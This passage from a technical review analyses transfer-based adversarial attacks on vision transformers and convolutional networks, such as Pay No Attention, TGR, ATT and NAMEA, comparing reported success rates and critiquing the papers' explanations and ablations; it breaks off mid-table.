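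When the attack already favours large changes because of the size reward, closing the route adds 11.9 points on transformers instead of 15.5, and 5.8 instead of 8.1 on undefended convolutional networks. The gain should largely vanish in this test if closing the route helps only by letting the attack make larger changes within the same pixel limit. Larger changes may therefore account for roughly a quarter of the benefit, but most of it must have another source.

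Removing the gradient through the attention weights also helped against other transformers, which is more surprising than the gain against convolutional networks. An attacker might expect a gradient that tries to shift attention to be useless against a convolutional network, which has no attention weights, but it could have been valuable against other transformers if they directed attention in a similar way. The queries and keys of separately trained transformers apparently differ enough that a change designed to redirect attention in one often fails to do so in another. This reading fits Wei and colleagues' view that the attack avoids "highly model-specific properties of attention".

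### How well the result holds up

Ming and colleagues reran Pay No Attention with momentum on all four surrogates. Their comparison also includes variance tuning, which adjusts the gradient at the pixels according to how much it varies across inputs close to the image. Variance tuning is a useful reference point because it treats all components of the network alike. The figures are black-box averages that pool the undefended and defended convolutional networks.

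| Surrogate | Targets | MIM | Skip Gradient Method | Pay No Attention | Variance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformers | 49.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CNNs | 24.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 36.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% | 51.1% |
| PiT-B | CNNs | 25.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 39.5% |
| CaiT-S/24 | Transformers | 70.1% | 81.5% | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| CaiT-S/24 | CNNs | 36.6% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
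| Visformer-S | Transformers | 42.5% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| Visformer-S | CNNs | 32.1% | 26.7% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

Closing the attention-weight route improves on MIM by at least eight points in all eight rows. The images still fool their own surrogate at least 99.7% of the time, so the remaining routes are enough to attack it successfully. The Skip Gradient Method improves on MIM in five rows and beats Pay No Attention in only one, where the surrogate is CaiT-S/24 and the targets are transformers.

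The Skip Gradient Method damps the gradient through the attention weights, the values and the MLPs. If all three routes carried equally surrogate-specific gradient, damping them together should work at least as well as blocking the attention-weight route alone. From ViT-B/16 to convolutional networks it works much worse, at 23.5% against 33.4%. One likely reason is that damping whole branches discards useful gradient from the values or the MLPs. However, the two methods also differ in strength, because the Skip Gradient Method only reduces the gradient and the other method removes it. A different damping factor could change the ranking.

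With ViT-B/16 and Visformer-S as surrogates, variance tuning matches Pay No Attention against transformers and does slightly better against convolutional networks. An attacker can therefore get gains of this size from those surrogates without treating attention differently from other components. The evidence for a special problem with attention weights is stronger for PiT-B, where Pay No Attention leads by 12.8 points on transformers and 4.7 on convolutional networks. Running both methods together would show whether they remove the same unhelpful gradient. If Pay No Attention added little to variance tuning, its benefit would probably come from a steadier gradient rather than from anything particular to attention.

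### Do weaker interactions between patches explain the gain?

Wei and colleagues offer a second explanation besides the model-specific nature of attention. They argue that blocking the gradient through the attention weights keeps the perturbations on different patches from interacting strongly, and that weakly interacting perturbations transfer better. The latter claim comes from work on the Interaction-Reduced attack (IR), which found a negative correlation between interaction and transfer.

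Interaction here means that changing two patches together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. The Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory, makes this precise. Let $f(S)$ be the surrogate's loss when only the patches in a set $S$ carry their perturbations. The interaction between patches $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(S \cup \{a,b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)\big]$$

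where the average runs over sets of other patches, with weights that the index specifies. If each patch alone raises the loss by 1 and the two together raise it by 3, their interaction in that context is 1.

Attention weights do create interactions of this kind. The earlier example of a head with two tokens shows how. Starting from $z = (1, 0)$, the output for the first token is 0.731. Raising the first token to 2 adds 1.233 to that output, and raising the second token to 1 adds 0.269. Raising both adds only 1.150, so the interaction is

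$$1.150 - 1.233 - 0.269 = -0.352$$

With the attention weights frozen at 0.731 and 0.269, the two changes add 0.731 and 0.269 to the output when made separately, and 1 when made together. The interaction is zero because the output is now a linear function of the tokens. Other starting values can make the interaction positive when the weights are free to change, but freezing the weights always removes it within a single attention module.

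The explanation does not necessarily follow from this, for two reasons. First, a stop-gradient freezes the attention weights only during the backward pass. The surrogate still recomputes its attention at every step, and the interaction index depends on the resulting loss, so perturbed patches can still interact. Closing the route only stops the gradient from steering the attack toward those interactions. Second, the value route mixes tokens and the MLPs then apply non-linear functions to the mixture, so the gradient can still steer the attack toward some interactions between patches.

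IR provides a more direct test because it penalises interactions during the attack. Wei and colleagues used it as a baseline and found that, averaged over surrogates and targets, it raised the plain iterative attack's success rate from 26.2% to 27.1% on transformers, from 14.2% to 14.5% on undefended convolutional networks, and from 6.2% to 6.4% on defended ones. If weaker interactions were the main reason for Pay No Attention's gain of 12 to 16 points with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, IR should have raised success rates by more.

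IR might have failed for a different reason, though. It was designed for convolutional networks, and Wei and colleagues kept the original settings. Other attacks designed for convolutional networks also did badly on transformers. The translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, averaged 20.9% against them, below the plain iterative attack. Perhaps the IR penalty barely reduced interactions in a vision transformer, in which case its small gain is weak evidence about how much interactions matter.

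Measuring the interaction index on finished images made with the route open and closed would settle this. The explanation holds only if interactions are weaker in the images made with the route closed, and if images with weaker interactions transfer better even among those made by the same attack. Wei and colleagues did not report such measurements. Their other account, in which the attention gradient is too specific to the surrogate, fits the results without assuming anything about interactions, so it is the better supported of the two for now.

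### Adding routes instead of closing them

In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) added routes for the gradient rather than closing them. They first scaled down the gradient of each kind of component in turn and found that the skip connections had the greatest influence on transfer. This supports the Skip Gradient Method but is not independent evidence for it, because only the balance between skip and branch gradients affects the attack.

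They took the result as a reason to send more gradient back directly from deeper blocks. Their method adds links between distant parts of the network that have no effect on its prediction. An ordinary skip connection could not do this, since adding one to a trained network would change what it computes. A link can be "virtual" because software can separate a quantity's value from its derivative. One standard construction adds the term

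$$u - \operatorname{sg}(u)$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The two parts cancel in the forward pass, so the term is always zero, but only the first part passes gradient back. Virtual Dense Connection uses links of this general kind to carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLP blocks to earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues report improvements over earlier attacks of 8.2% between vision transformers and 7.2% from vision transformers to convolutional networks. Their results seem to conflict with those of Pay No Attention, which also reports better transfer but discards the gradient at the attention maps, whereas Zhang and colleagues send gradient from deep attention maps further back. The two results are compatible if the links between MLP blocks provide most of Zhang and colleagues' gain, or if gradient from deep attention maps becomes more useful when it bypasses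 the blocks in between. The reported improvements combine the effects of both kinds of link, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang, Mo and colleagues later reran Virtual Dense Connection from a base-sized vision transformer against three transformers and seven convolutional networks. The iterative attack had an average success rate of 12.0%. Virtual Dense Connection, which adds an elaborate set of links, averaged 15.2%, no better than the 15.6% of the Skip Gradient Method, which uses one damping factor. Combining these two methods gave 17.5%, while token gradient regularisation alone averaged 19.2%.

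Success rates in the rerun are low throughout, which limits what the ranking can show. Token gradient regularisation fooled ConViT-B 26.7% of the time in the rerun but 85.4% in Ming and colleagues' experiments. The surrogate's weights or the attack settings must differ greatly between the two, and either difference could favour one method over another. The gain from combining the two methods is more informative than their ranking, because it suggests that the virtual links and the damping have partly different effects.

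More recent work blocks the gradient selectively or changes the forward pass. Ming and colleagues block the gradient through attention completely only in the deeper layers and weaken it elsewhere. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, presented at a computer-vision conference in June 2025, Ren, Zhao and colleagues observed that earlier methods modified only the backward pass of vision transformer surrogates, and they altered the forward pass instead. Changing the forward pass gives an attacker more options, but it makes the cause of a gain harder to trace because it can change the surrogate's prediction and the gradient through every component at once.

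## Experiments that reweight the gradient token by token

Closing a route removes its gradient at every token. Other attacks leave the routes at least partly open and change the gradient only at chosen tokens, on the theory that a few tokens hold much of the surrogate-specific signal. In the comparison that most papers share, these attacks transfer better than those that only damp or close routes. However, researchers disagree about which tokens to weaken, and several of the attacks change more than the token gradients.

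### How token gradient regularisation works

Token gradient regularisation (TGR), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on the premise that unusually large token gradients tend to reflect peculiarities of the surrogate. The attack leaves the forward pass alone. As the gradient flows back, TGR edits it at three places in every block: the attention weights, the module that computes queries, keys and values (QKV), and the MLP. The procedure at the QKV module and the MLP has three steps:

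1. Multiply the whole gradient by the module's scaling factor, which is 0.75 for QKV and 0.25 for the MLP.
2. Take each channel separately and rank the tokens by their gradient in it. A channel is one position in the token vectors, and ViT-B/16 has 768 of them at the input to each module.
3. Set the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest gradients in that channel to zero.

Zhang and colleagues use $k = 1$, so TGR removes the gradients of two of the 197 tokens in each channel, and the two tokens can differ between channels. The rule makes more sense if TGR ranks gradients by signed value and deletes the most positive and the most negative. Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking as one of "magnitude", but deleting the gradient with the smallest absolute value would have almost no effect.

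Each number in the attention map belongs to a pair of tokens, so TGR uses a broader rule there. It multiplies the gradient by 0.25, finds the extreme entries in each head, and deletes the whole row and column containing each one. With two extreme entries, this deletes at most 784 of the 38,809 entries in a head, or about 2%.

Deleting a row has a cleaner effect than deleting a column, because the softmax ties the entries of a row together. If $a_{ij}$ is the gradient at the weight $A_{ij}$, the gradient at the score behind that weight is

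$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(a_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\,a_{ik}\Big)$$

Suppose an attention row has two weights of 0.5, with gradients of 4 and 1. The first score then receives a gradient of 0.75. If TGR deletes a column that crosses this row and removes only the 4, the first score receives −0.25 instead, so the attack pushes the first weight down rather than up. Deleting the whole row gives both scores a gradient of zero.

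The rule also has a much larger effect in the last block of ViT-B/16 than a figure of 1% or 2% suggests. The classifier reads only the class token, so the gradient entering this block's MLP is zero at all 196 patches. The class token therefore holds the extreme value in every channel, and TGR zeroes it, which blocks all gradient through the MLP branch. In the attention map, only the class token's row has any gradient, and the extreme entry lies in that row, so TGR blocks the attention-weight route as well. The gradient can leave the block only through the skip connections and most of the value route. TGR with $k = 1$ therefore includes the full effect of Pay No Attention in that block.

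### How much TGR improves transfer

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR's black-box average on other transformers was 69.8%, compared with 62.8% for Pay No Attention and 49.9% for MIM. On convolutional networks, TGR reached 36.9% and Pay No Attention 33.4%. Across all four surrogates, TGR's lead over Pay No Attention averages 8.8 points on transformers and 6.2 on convolutional networks. The lead is largest with PiT-B, at 14.8 points on transformers and 11.5 on convolutional networks. With CaiT-S/24, it is 5.6 points on transformers and only 1.6 on convolutional networks, which is close to the sampling error.

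These results reflect both scaling, which changes the balance between modules, and deletion, which removes particular tokens. Zhang and colleagues also applied TGR to one module at a time, but each of those tests still combined scaling and deletion.

The experiment that comes closest to separating the effects of deletion and scaling varied $k$ with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. At $k = 0$, TGR only scales the gradient and deletes nothing. The success rate rose when $k$ went from 0 to 1 and fell once $k$ passed 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to lower variance and the fall to a gradient that has moved too far from the original. The rise shows that deletion adds something to scaling. But going from 0 to 1 also closes the MLP branch and the attention-weight route in the last block, which could raise the success rate even if extreme tokens elsewhere in the network carried nothing unusual.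 Running TGR without deletion in the last block would separate these possibilities.

TGR can also improve transfer between convolutional networks, which have no tokens. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to the feature maps of ResNet-v2-152 and tested the images on other convolutional networks. The success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 was 67.6%, compared with 50.8% for MIM and 58.6% for variance tuning. Against the defended version of that network, variance tuning did better, with 21.5% to TGR's 17.2%. If trimming extreme gradients helps in a network without attention, at least part of what TGR removes from a transformer is probably not specific to transformers.

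### Halving the largest gradient

Ming and colleagues objected that the largest token gradient may belong to an important feature, so deleting it could discard useful signal. Their attack, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), multiplies the largest gradient in each channel by 0.5. At the attention weights, it does the same to all entries in the largest gradient's row and column. The complete attack adjusts the factor slightly from layer to layer, scales each module, and truncates the attention gradient in deep layers.

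The table compares the two attacks without patch dropping. The figures are black-box averages, and those for convolutional networks combine the undefended and defended models.

| Surrogate | TGR, transformers | ATT, transformers | TGR, CNNs | ATT, CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 69.8% | 77.4% | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| PiT-B | 78.7% | 85.9% | 55.7% | 63.6% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 84.8% | 91.2% | 46.3% | 60.5% |
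| Visformer-S | 62.7% | 67.0% | 48.7% | 61.7% |

ATT outperforms the other methods in every row by more than sampling error can explain. Tuning may account for some of the difference, since Ming and colleagues adjusted ATT's module factors for each surrogate but kept the published settings for the others.

Ming and colleagues tested halving the largest gradients on its own, without the layer-to-layer adjustment, the truncation or the patch dropping. Adversarial examples made this way on ViT-B/16 fooled undefended convolutional networks 46.2% of the time and defended ones 33.0%. The rates were 42.7% and 29.3% for TGR, and 49.8% and 36.0% for the complete ATT gradient rule. On these figures, the halving accounts for about half of ATT's lead over TGR, without any rebalancing of the modules.

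That estimate needs some caution because other figures in the paper conflict with it. The rates with the layer-to-layer adjustment were 47.5% and 33.6%, but a second table lists only 43.3% and 29.7% for the same rule with patch dropping added, although patch dropping improved the complete attack. The second table's numbers also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for different modules, so at least one set of labels must be wrong.

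A test on adversarially trained transformers shows a limit to ATT's advantage. Ming and colleagues compared ATT with TGR, each with its own form of patch dropping, on robust and ordinary versions of three target models. These are the success rates with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

| Target | Robust, unaltered images | Robust, TGR | Robust, ATT | Ordinary, TGR | Ordinary, ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
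| DeiT-S | 13.9% | 27.7% | 28.8% | 85.1% | 93.7% |
| Swin-B | 5.4% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| XCiT-S | 46.8% | 56.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 68.6% |

ATT leads by 9 to 16 points on the ordinary models and by about one point or less on the robust ones. Most of the extra signal ATT recovers therefore seems to be signal that ordinary transformers share but robust ones have learned not to use.

### Does lower variance explain the gains?

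Zhang and colleagues and Ming and colleagues give the same reason for their results: extreme token gradients raise the variance of the gradient, and high variance makes the attack overfit to the surrogate. Variance here is the mean squared distance from the average. Suppose four tokens have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 9 in some channel. The average is 3, and the variance is

$$\frac{(1-3)^2 + (1-3)^2 + (1-3)^2 + (9-3)^2}{4} = 12$$

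The table shows how different edits affect the gradient. The last column shows the variance divided by the square of the average, a measure of unevenness that does not depend on the gradient's overall size.

| Edit | Token gradients | Variance | Variance ÷ average² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Halve the largest | 1, 1, 1, 4.5 | 2.30 | 0.65 |
| Set the largest to zero | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
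| Multiply everything by 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Ming and colleagues prove that reducing the largest gradient lowers the variance under certain conditions. If the rule multiplies the largest of $n$ gradients, $g_j$, by γ, the variance falls by

$$\Delta = \frac{1-\gamma}{n}\,g_j\,\Big[(g_j - \bar g) + (\gamma g_j - \bar g_{\text{new}})\Big]$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar g_{\text{new}}$ are the averages before and after the change. In the example, $\Delta = 0.125 \times 9 \times (6 + 2.625) = 9.70$, which takes the variance from 12 to 2.30. The proof assumes that the largest gradient stands far above the average and still does so after the reduction. Without that assumption the result can reverse. Gradients of 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a variance of 0.19, and halving the 11 raises it to 3.80. ATT edits the largest gradient in every channel, whether or not it is an outlier.

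The theorem does not link variance to transfer. Deleting the largest gradient leaves far less variance than halving it (0.19 versus 2.30), so deletion should transfer better if lower variance is what matters. But ATT, which halves the gradient, transfers better than TGR, which deletes it. Ming and colleagues can reasonably reply that deletion also destroys useful features, but then an attacker cannot use variance alone to decide how strongly to suppress a token.

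A further problem is that scaling down the entire gradient lowers its variance without changing the adversarial image, because the attack discards any common factor. Multiplying every gradient by 0.25, for example, cuts the variance from 12 to 0.75, less than a third of what remains after halving the largest gradient. In general, a factor $s$ multiplies the variance by $s^2$, so TGR's factors of 0.25 and 0.75 reduce the variance where they apply to about 6% and 56% of its original value before TGR deletes anything.

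To support their explanation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average gradient variance in three groups of ViT-B/16 blocks during the attack, using 100 images. The table lists their figures beside the black-box averages.

| Attack | Variance, deep blocks | Variance, middle blocks | Variance, shallow blocks | Success, transformers | Success, CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 7.5 | 37.6 | 70.9 | 49.9% | 24.9% |
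| Variance tuning | 4.0 | 19.1 | 34.0 | 62.4% | 36.0% |
| TGR | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 69.8% | 36.9% |

The gradient's variance grows from the deep blocks back to the shallow ones, about 9.5-fold with MIM and 3.9-fold with TGR. TGR's scaling could account for this difference without any deletions. The centres of the deep and shallow groups are eight blocks, or 16 branches, apart. If every branch enlarges the gradient by the same proportion, a 9.5-fold growth in variance requires about 7% per branch. Multiplying the attention branches' contribution by TGR's factor of 0.75 and the MLPs' by 0.25 reduces the growth to 3.1-fold, slightly below the 3.9-fold that Zhang and colleagues measured with deletions included. This calculation is crude because real gradients are vectors that can partly cancel. Measuring the variance at $k = 0$ would test the explanation properly.

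Success rates rise as the variance falls, but not in proportion. From variance tuning to TGR, the variance in the shallow blocks drops by about four-fifths, while success rises by 7.4 points on other transformers and only 0.9 on convolutional networks. Less overfitting in general should help against both kinds of target.

#### Variation between tokens and variation between images

The argument also conflates two kinds of gradient variation. Variance tuning (VMI) tries to reduce how much the gradient at a given pixel changes between nearby images, while TGR and ATT reduce how much the gradient differs between tokens within a single image.

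Gradients can vary across tokens without varying across nearby images, and vice versa. Suppose the token gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 9 at an image and at every image near it. Their variance across tokens is 12 and their variance across images is zero, so VMI makes no correction, but TGR still deletes the 9. If all four tokens instead have a gradient of 3 at one image and −1 at its neighbour, the variance across tokens is zero at both images, but each token's gradient has a variance of 4 across the two.

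For VMI, the connection with overfitting is fairly clear, because a gradient direction that reverses after a tiny change to the image is unlikely to work on another model. This argument does not apply to a gradient that is large at one token and stays large at every nearby image, since that token might show the part of the object that most classifiers rely on. Zhang and colleagues cite the work on variance tuning when they claim that extreme token gradients are unstable and model-specific, but they measured differences between tokens and blocks, which cannot show instability between images.

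VMI also lowered the variance inside the blocks by about half, even though it corrects the gradient only at the pixels. It probably did so by leading the attack to different images, where the surrogate's gradients were smaller or more even. The lower variance in the blocks may therefore be partly a result of a better attack, as well as a possible cause of one.

Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the link between reducing gradient variance and improving transfer "still lacked theoretical support". They also found that smoothing the variance more strongly between layers did not always improve transfer. The experiments support trimming large token gradients as a practical technique much more strongly than they support the claim that it works by reducing variance.

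### Weakening small gradients instead

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size. They argue that large gradients give an attack its strength and that overfitting comes mainly from small ones, which they call mild gradients. Their method, Gradient Normalization Scaling, works on channels rather than tokens. It calculates the average absolute gradient in each channel, and then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages. A channel counts as mild if its average lies below $\mu + u\sigma$, where $u$ is usually 1. The method multiplies the gradient $g$ in a mild channel by

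$$\tanh\left(\left|\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\right|\right)$$

This factor is close to 1 for gradients far from μ and falls to zero at μ. If the printed formula applies to each entry separately, it most strongly suppresses positive gradients of average size, rather than small gradients. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, an entry of 2 becomes 0, while 5 becomes 4.98, 0.5 becomes 0.45, and −2 keeps over 99.9% of its size. The theory gives no reason to single out positive gradients of average size.

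Zhu and colleagues support their view with a comparison on ViT-B/16, where removing the mild gradients gave a higher success rate than removing the extreme ones at every value of $u$ they tried. This is weaker evidence against TGR than it appears, because their extreme gradients are whole channels with large averages, while TGR deletes two tokens in every channel. Removing the largest channels also removes a greater share of the total gradient, which would harm an attack even if large and small gradients were equally transferable. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of gradient in both cases.

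Their main results come from combining the method with high-frequency adaptation, which averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image with noise added to their frequency components. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, the combined attack averaged 83.7% on other transformers and 58.9% on convolutional networks, while TGR averaged 75.3% and 44.7% in the same experiments. That TGR rate on transformers is 5.5 points higher than the one Zhang and colleagues reported, although the two papers' figures for MIM agree to within 0.2 points, so the 83.7% is not directly comparable with ATT's 77.4%.

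Much of the improvement probably comes from the frequency step. An attack designed for convolutional networks, which also works in the frequency domain but has no rule for transformer gradients, averaged 72.5% on transformers and 56.4% on convolutional networks. The combined attack beat it by only 2.5 points on convolutional networks. Zhu and colleagues also varied $u$ from −1 to 1. If the channel averages follow a bell curve, this raises the share of channels counted as mild from about 16% to 84%. Yet the average moved only from 82.3% to 83.8% on transformers and from 56.8% to 58.8% on convolutional networks. If mild gradients were the main source of overfitting, treating five times as many channels should have made more difference.

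### Weighting tokens by importance

ATT, TGR and Gradient Normalization Scaling all judge a gradient by its own size. The attack that Guesmi and Shafique (2025) present in *TESSER* judges a token by its content in the forward pass instead. It takes the length of each token's vector as a measure of importance, citing earlier work that found longer vectors to be more informative. It rescales these lengths so that the least important token scores 0 and the most important scores 1, and multiplies token $i$'s gradient by

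$$s_i = \gamma_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(1 - \hat\alpha_i)$$

where $\hat\alpha_i$ is the importance score and $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ is 0.5. Guesmi and Shafique describe the purpose as preserving the gradient at important tokens and suppressing it at the rest. With a positive λ, though, the formula does the reverse. If λ is 0.5, the most important token receives a factor of 0.5 and the least important receives 1. Only a negative λ would match the description. The direction of the weighting is the whole point of the method, so a success rate tells a reader little about important tokens until someone confirms which version produced it.

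The rules conflict when a token is both important and has a large gradient. Suppose the token with the 9 in the earlier example is one such token. Without any edit, it supplies 75% of the total gradient. Halving its gradient lowers its share to 60%, and deleting it lowers the share to zero. Keeping its gradient whole and halving the other three raises its share to 86%.

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TESSER fools the other seven transformers 80.8% of the time on average, 3.4 points more than ATT. Guesmi and Shafique report 83.2%, but that average includes the surrogate, which the attack always fools, while their ATT average excludes it. Over all four surrogates, the corrected lead is 4.6 points rather than the 7.2 they claim. TESSER's lead from ViT-B/16 is much larger on convolutional networks, at 53.6% against 43.9% for ATT.

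TESSER also blurs the image slightly at every step and adopts ATT's module scaling and truncation, with settings tuned for each surrogate. The blur plausibly explains the gain on convolutional networks, because it suppresses fine detail that Guesmi and Shafique expect to transfer poorly between architectures. In their measurements, the token weighting alone had little effect on this detail. High frequencies made up 53–56% of the energy in ATT's perturbations, about 52–55% with the weighting alone, and 45–47% with the blur added.

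Their other evidence for the weighting is a set of heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions most relevant to a model's prediction. They observe that the highlighted regions still overlap with the object after the attack. This is compatible with their account, but it does not show whether the tokens with longer vectors supplied the transferable part of the gradient. Like Ming and colleagues, they acknowledge that their explanation lacks formal support.

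Reversing the weights, or shuffling them among the tokens with everything else fixed, would test more directly whether token importance explains why the attack transfers. If the attack transferred equally well with shuffled weights, importance could not be the reason. A similar control for TGR would delete two random tokens in each channel, and TGR ought to beat that version.

### Dropping patches at random or by importance

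PatchOut, by Wei and colleagues, randomly selects among patches in the image itself. Zhang and colleagues added it to attacks that already used momentum. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, PatchOut raised MIM's success rate on undefended convolutional networks from 29.0% to 31.3%, and TGR's from 42.7% to 46.7%. The gain over TGR, which already trims the token gradients, suggests that the two methods reduce overfitting in partly different ways.

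Ming and colleagues made the dropping depend on importance. They calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each patch from the features and gradients in the surrogate's second-to-last layer, using a procedure based on Grad-CAM. Patches with low scores are more likely to lose their perturbation, and the number dropped grows from step to step. At step $t$ of $T$ they replace a patch's score $c$ with

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-c)$$

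and keep the patch when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below $\alpha c_t - \beta$, where α and β control how many patches remain. With α at 1 and β at 0, a patch that scores 0.2 has a 92% chance of staying at the first of ten steps and a 20% chance at the last. For a patch that scores 0.9 the chance falls only from 99% to 90%.

Ming and colleagues tested ATT with guided dropping and with random dropping, and guided dropping had the higher success rate for every surrogate and every group of targets. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the success rate on transformers was 80.3% with guided dropping and 77.1% with random dropping. The corresponding rates were 54.1% and 51.7% on undefended convolutional networks, and 38.7% and 37.1% on defended ones. The gain averaged about 3.6 points across all surrogates and targets.

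This gain could come from the importance scores, from the newly introduced growth in the number of dropped patches, or from dropping more patches overall. Ming and colleagues set their method to drop at least as many patches as PatchOut, but they assumed PatchOut discards 130. Wei and colleagues' PatchOut attack keeps 130 and discards 66. Unless Ming and colleagues also ran PatchOut with 130 discarded patches, their method dropped about twice as many. Random dropping on the same growing schedule would show what the importance scores add.

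### Attended and unattended regions of the image

The guided method concentrates the attack on regions that matter to the surrogate. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* that regions outside a model's attention also carry transferable signal, especially between transformers and convolutional networks. They use "attention" to mean the regions that Grad-CAM highlights, so their results do not concern the attention weights inside a transformer.

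The first experiment used random noise to cover the regions that ResNet-18 attends to. As the noise covered more of them, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by less than 10%. The two kinds of model evidently rely on different parts of many images, so regions that one kind hardly uses may be useful for attacking the other.

The NAMEA attack uses four small surrogates: two transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) and two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3). Each update of the image combines two series of 16 inner steps, and each inner step uses one randomly chosen surrogate. One series follows the ordinary gradient. In the other, the attack covers the surrogate's attended region with noise before computing the gradient, so the surrogate has to classify the image from the remaining regions. NAMEA then adds the final gradients of the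 two series, excluding the attended region from the second series' gradient.

With momentum and changes to each pixel value limited to 8 out of 255, half the usual limit, NAMEA had an average success rate of 58.7% against nine transformers and 63.2% against eight convolutional networks. The strongest competing ensemble attack, which used 28 saved versions of the same four surrogates, averaged 50.5% and 55.0%.

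The ablations are more informative about where the signal lies. Removing the series for unattended regions lowered the average success rate by 9.2 points, and removing the ordinary series lowered it by 7.4. An attack using only the gradient from unattended regions thus did 1.8 points better than one using only the ordinary gradient. Zou and colleagues report that their averages deviated by less than 0.6% over five trials, so the difference is probably not due to chance. They describe the ordinary series as the attention step, but its formula applies no mask, so its gradient covers the whole image. The ablation therefore compares unattended regions with the whole image and does not isolate the contribution of attended regions.

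Controls run by Zou and colleagues make a fairly good case that the neglected regions contribute something of their own when the surrogates include both architectures, beyond the more varied inputs that any second series of steps could supply. NAMEA did better than versions that replaced the masking with random transformations of the image, and better than versions whose second series used only the attended regions or random square patches. The noise also contributes, since filling the covered regions with a constant value instead of noise lowered the success rate by about 2.7 points in the attack without momentum.

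NAMEA also uses Zhu and colleagues' rule for weakening small gradients in its transformer surrogates, and another rule that strengthens the middle layers of its convolutional surrogates. Removing both rules weakened the attack by only 2 points. The choice of image regions mattered several times as much in this attack as reweighting gradients inside the networks.

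## Ablations that compare attention, query-key-value and MLP modules

Token gradient regularisation (TGR) and Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) both damp the gradient at the attention weights, the query-key-value (QKV) module and the MLP. Both papers include an ablation, which switches the damping on and off at each module to see what it contributes. Three modules give eight combinations, from no damping to damping at all three.

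In these tables, "on" means that the attack damps the gradient at that module, and "off" means that the module passes its gradient back unchanged. A gain from "on" therefore points to surrogate-specific signal in that module. Ming and colleagues describe damping at the attention weights as "attacking the attention module", which a reader could mistakenly take to mean that the attack relies more heavily on attention.

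### The surrogate's own score in the TGR results

Zhang and colleagues used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Their ablation gives a success rate on transformers of 56.2% with no damping and 73.6% with all three modules damped. Both are higher than the black-box averages for the same two attacks, which are 49.9% for MIM and 69.8% for TGR. The difference arises because the ablation counts the surrogate as one of the targets. MIM's rates on all eight transformers, including 100% on ViT-B/16 itself, average

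$$\frac{100 + 34.5 + 64.1 + 36.5 + 64.3 + 50.2 + 33.8 + 66.0}{8} = 56.2$$

and TGR's rates average 73.6 in the same way. An average $x$ that includes a surrogate at 100% can be converted into a black-box average with

$$\frac{8x - 100}{7}$$

Zhang and colleagues do not list the surrogate's rate for the six combinations in between, but it was probably close to 100%, since it was 100% at both ends. The table applies the correction only to the transformer column because the convolutional columns don't need it.

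| Modules damped by TGR | Other transformers | Undefended CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 29.0% | 19.5% |
| Attention | 62.7% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| QKV | 59.0% | 33.7% | 23.1% |
| MLP | 51.2% | 30.0% | 19.9% |
| Attention and QKV | 65.4% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 64.9% | 39.4% | 26.6% |
| QKV and MLP | 61.1% | 35.5% | 23.7% |
| All three | 69.8% | 42.7% | 29.3% |

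Before rounding, damping only the attention module adds 12.8 points on other transformers, damping only QKV adds 9.1, and damping only the MLP adds 1.3. The order is the same on both groups of convolutional networks. The MLP's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

TGR scales the attention weights and the MLP by the same factor, so a milder setting does not explain why scaling the MLP improved transfer so little. But equal factors can remove very different amounts of gradient, and the amount removed is a poor predictor of how much transfer improves. Ren and colleagues compared how much several attacks shrink the gradient at the attention maps and concluded that shrinking it can improve transfer, but that the relationship is not simply linear.

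### Leaving one module out

The same table also allows a comparison that starts from the complete attack and restores the full gradient at one module at a time. For TGR, removing the attention damping weakens the attack most, by 7.6 points in the published figures, compared with 4.3 for QKV and 3.9 for the MLP. With the surrogate excluded, the drops are 8.7, 4.9 and 4.5 points. Attention still matters most, but the MLP, which seemed almost irrelevant when damped alone, matters nearly as much as QKV here.

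Ming and colleagues ran their ablation on all four surrogates. Their undamped rows match MIM's black-box averages, so those rows need no correction. When they damped one module at a time, attention gave the highest success rate on transformers for every surrogate except CaiT-S/24, where the MLP did. They concluded that attention is the most useful module to treat in almost all cases. Leaving one module out gives different results. The last three columns show the change in percentage points from the complete attack.

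| Surrogate | Targets | Complete ATT | Without attention damping | Without QKV damping | Without MLP damping |
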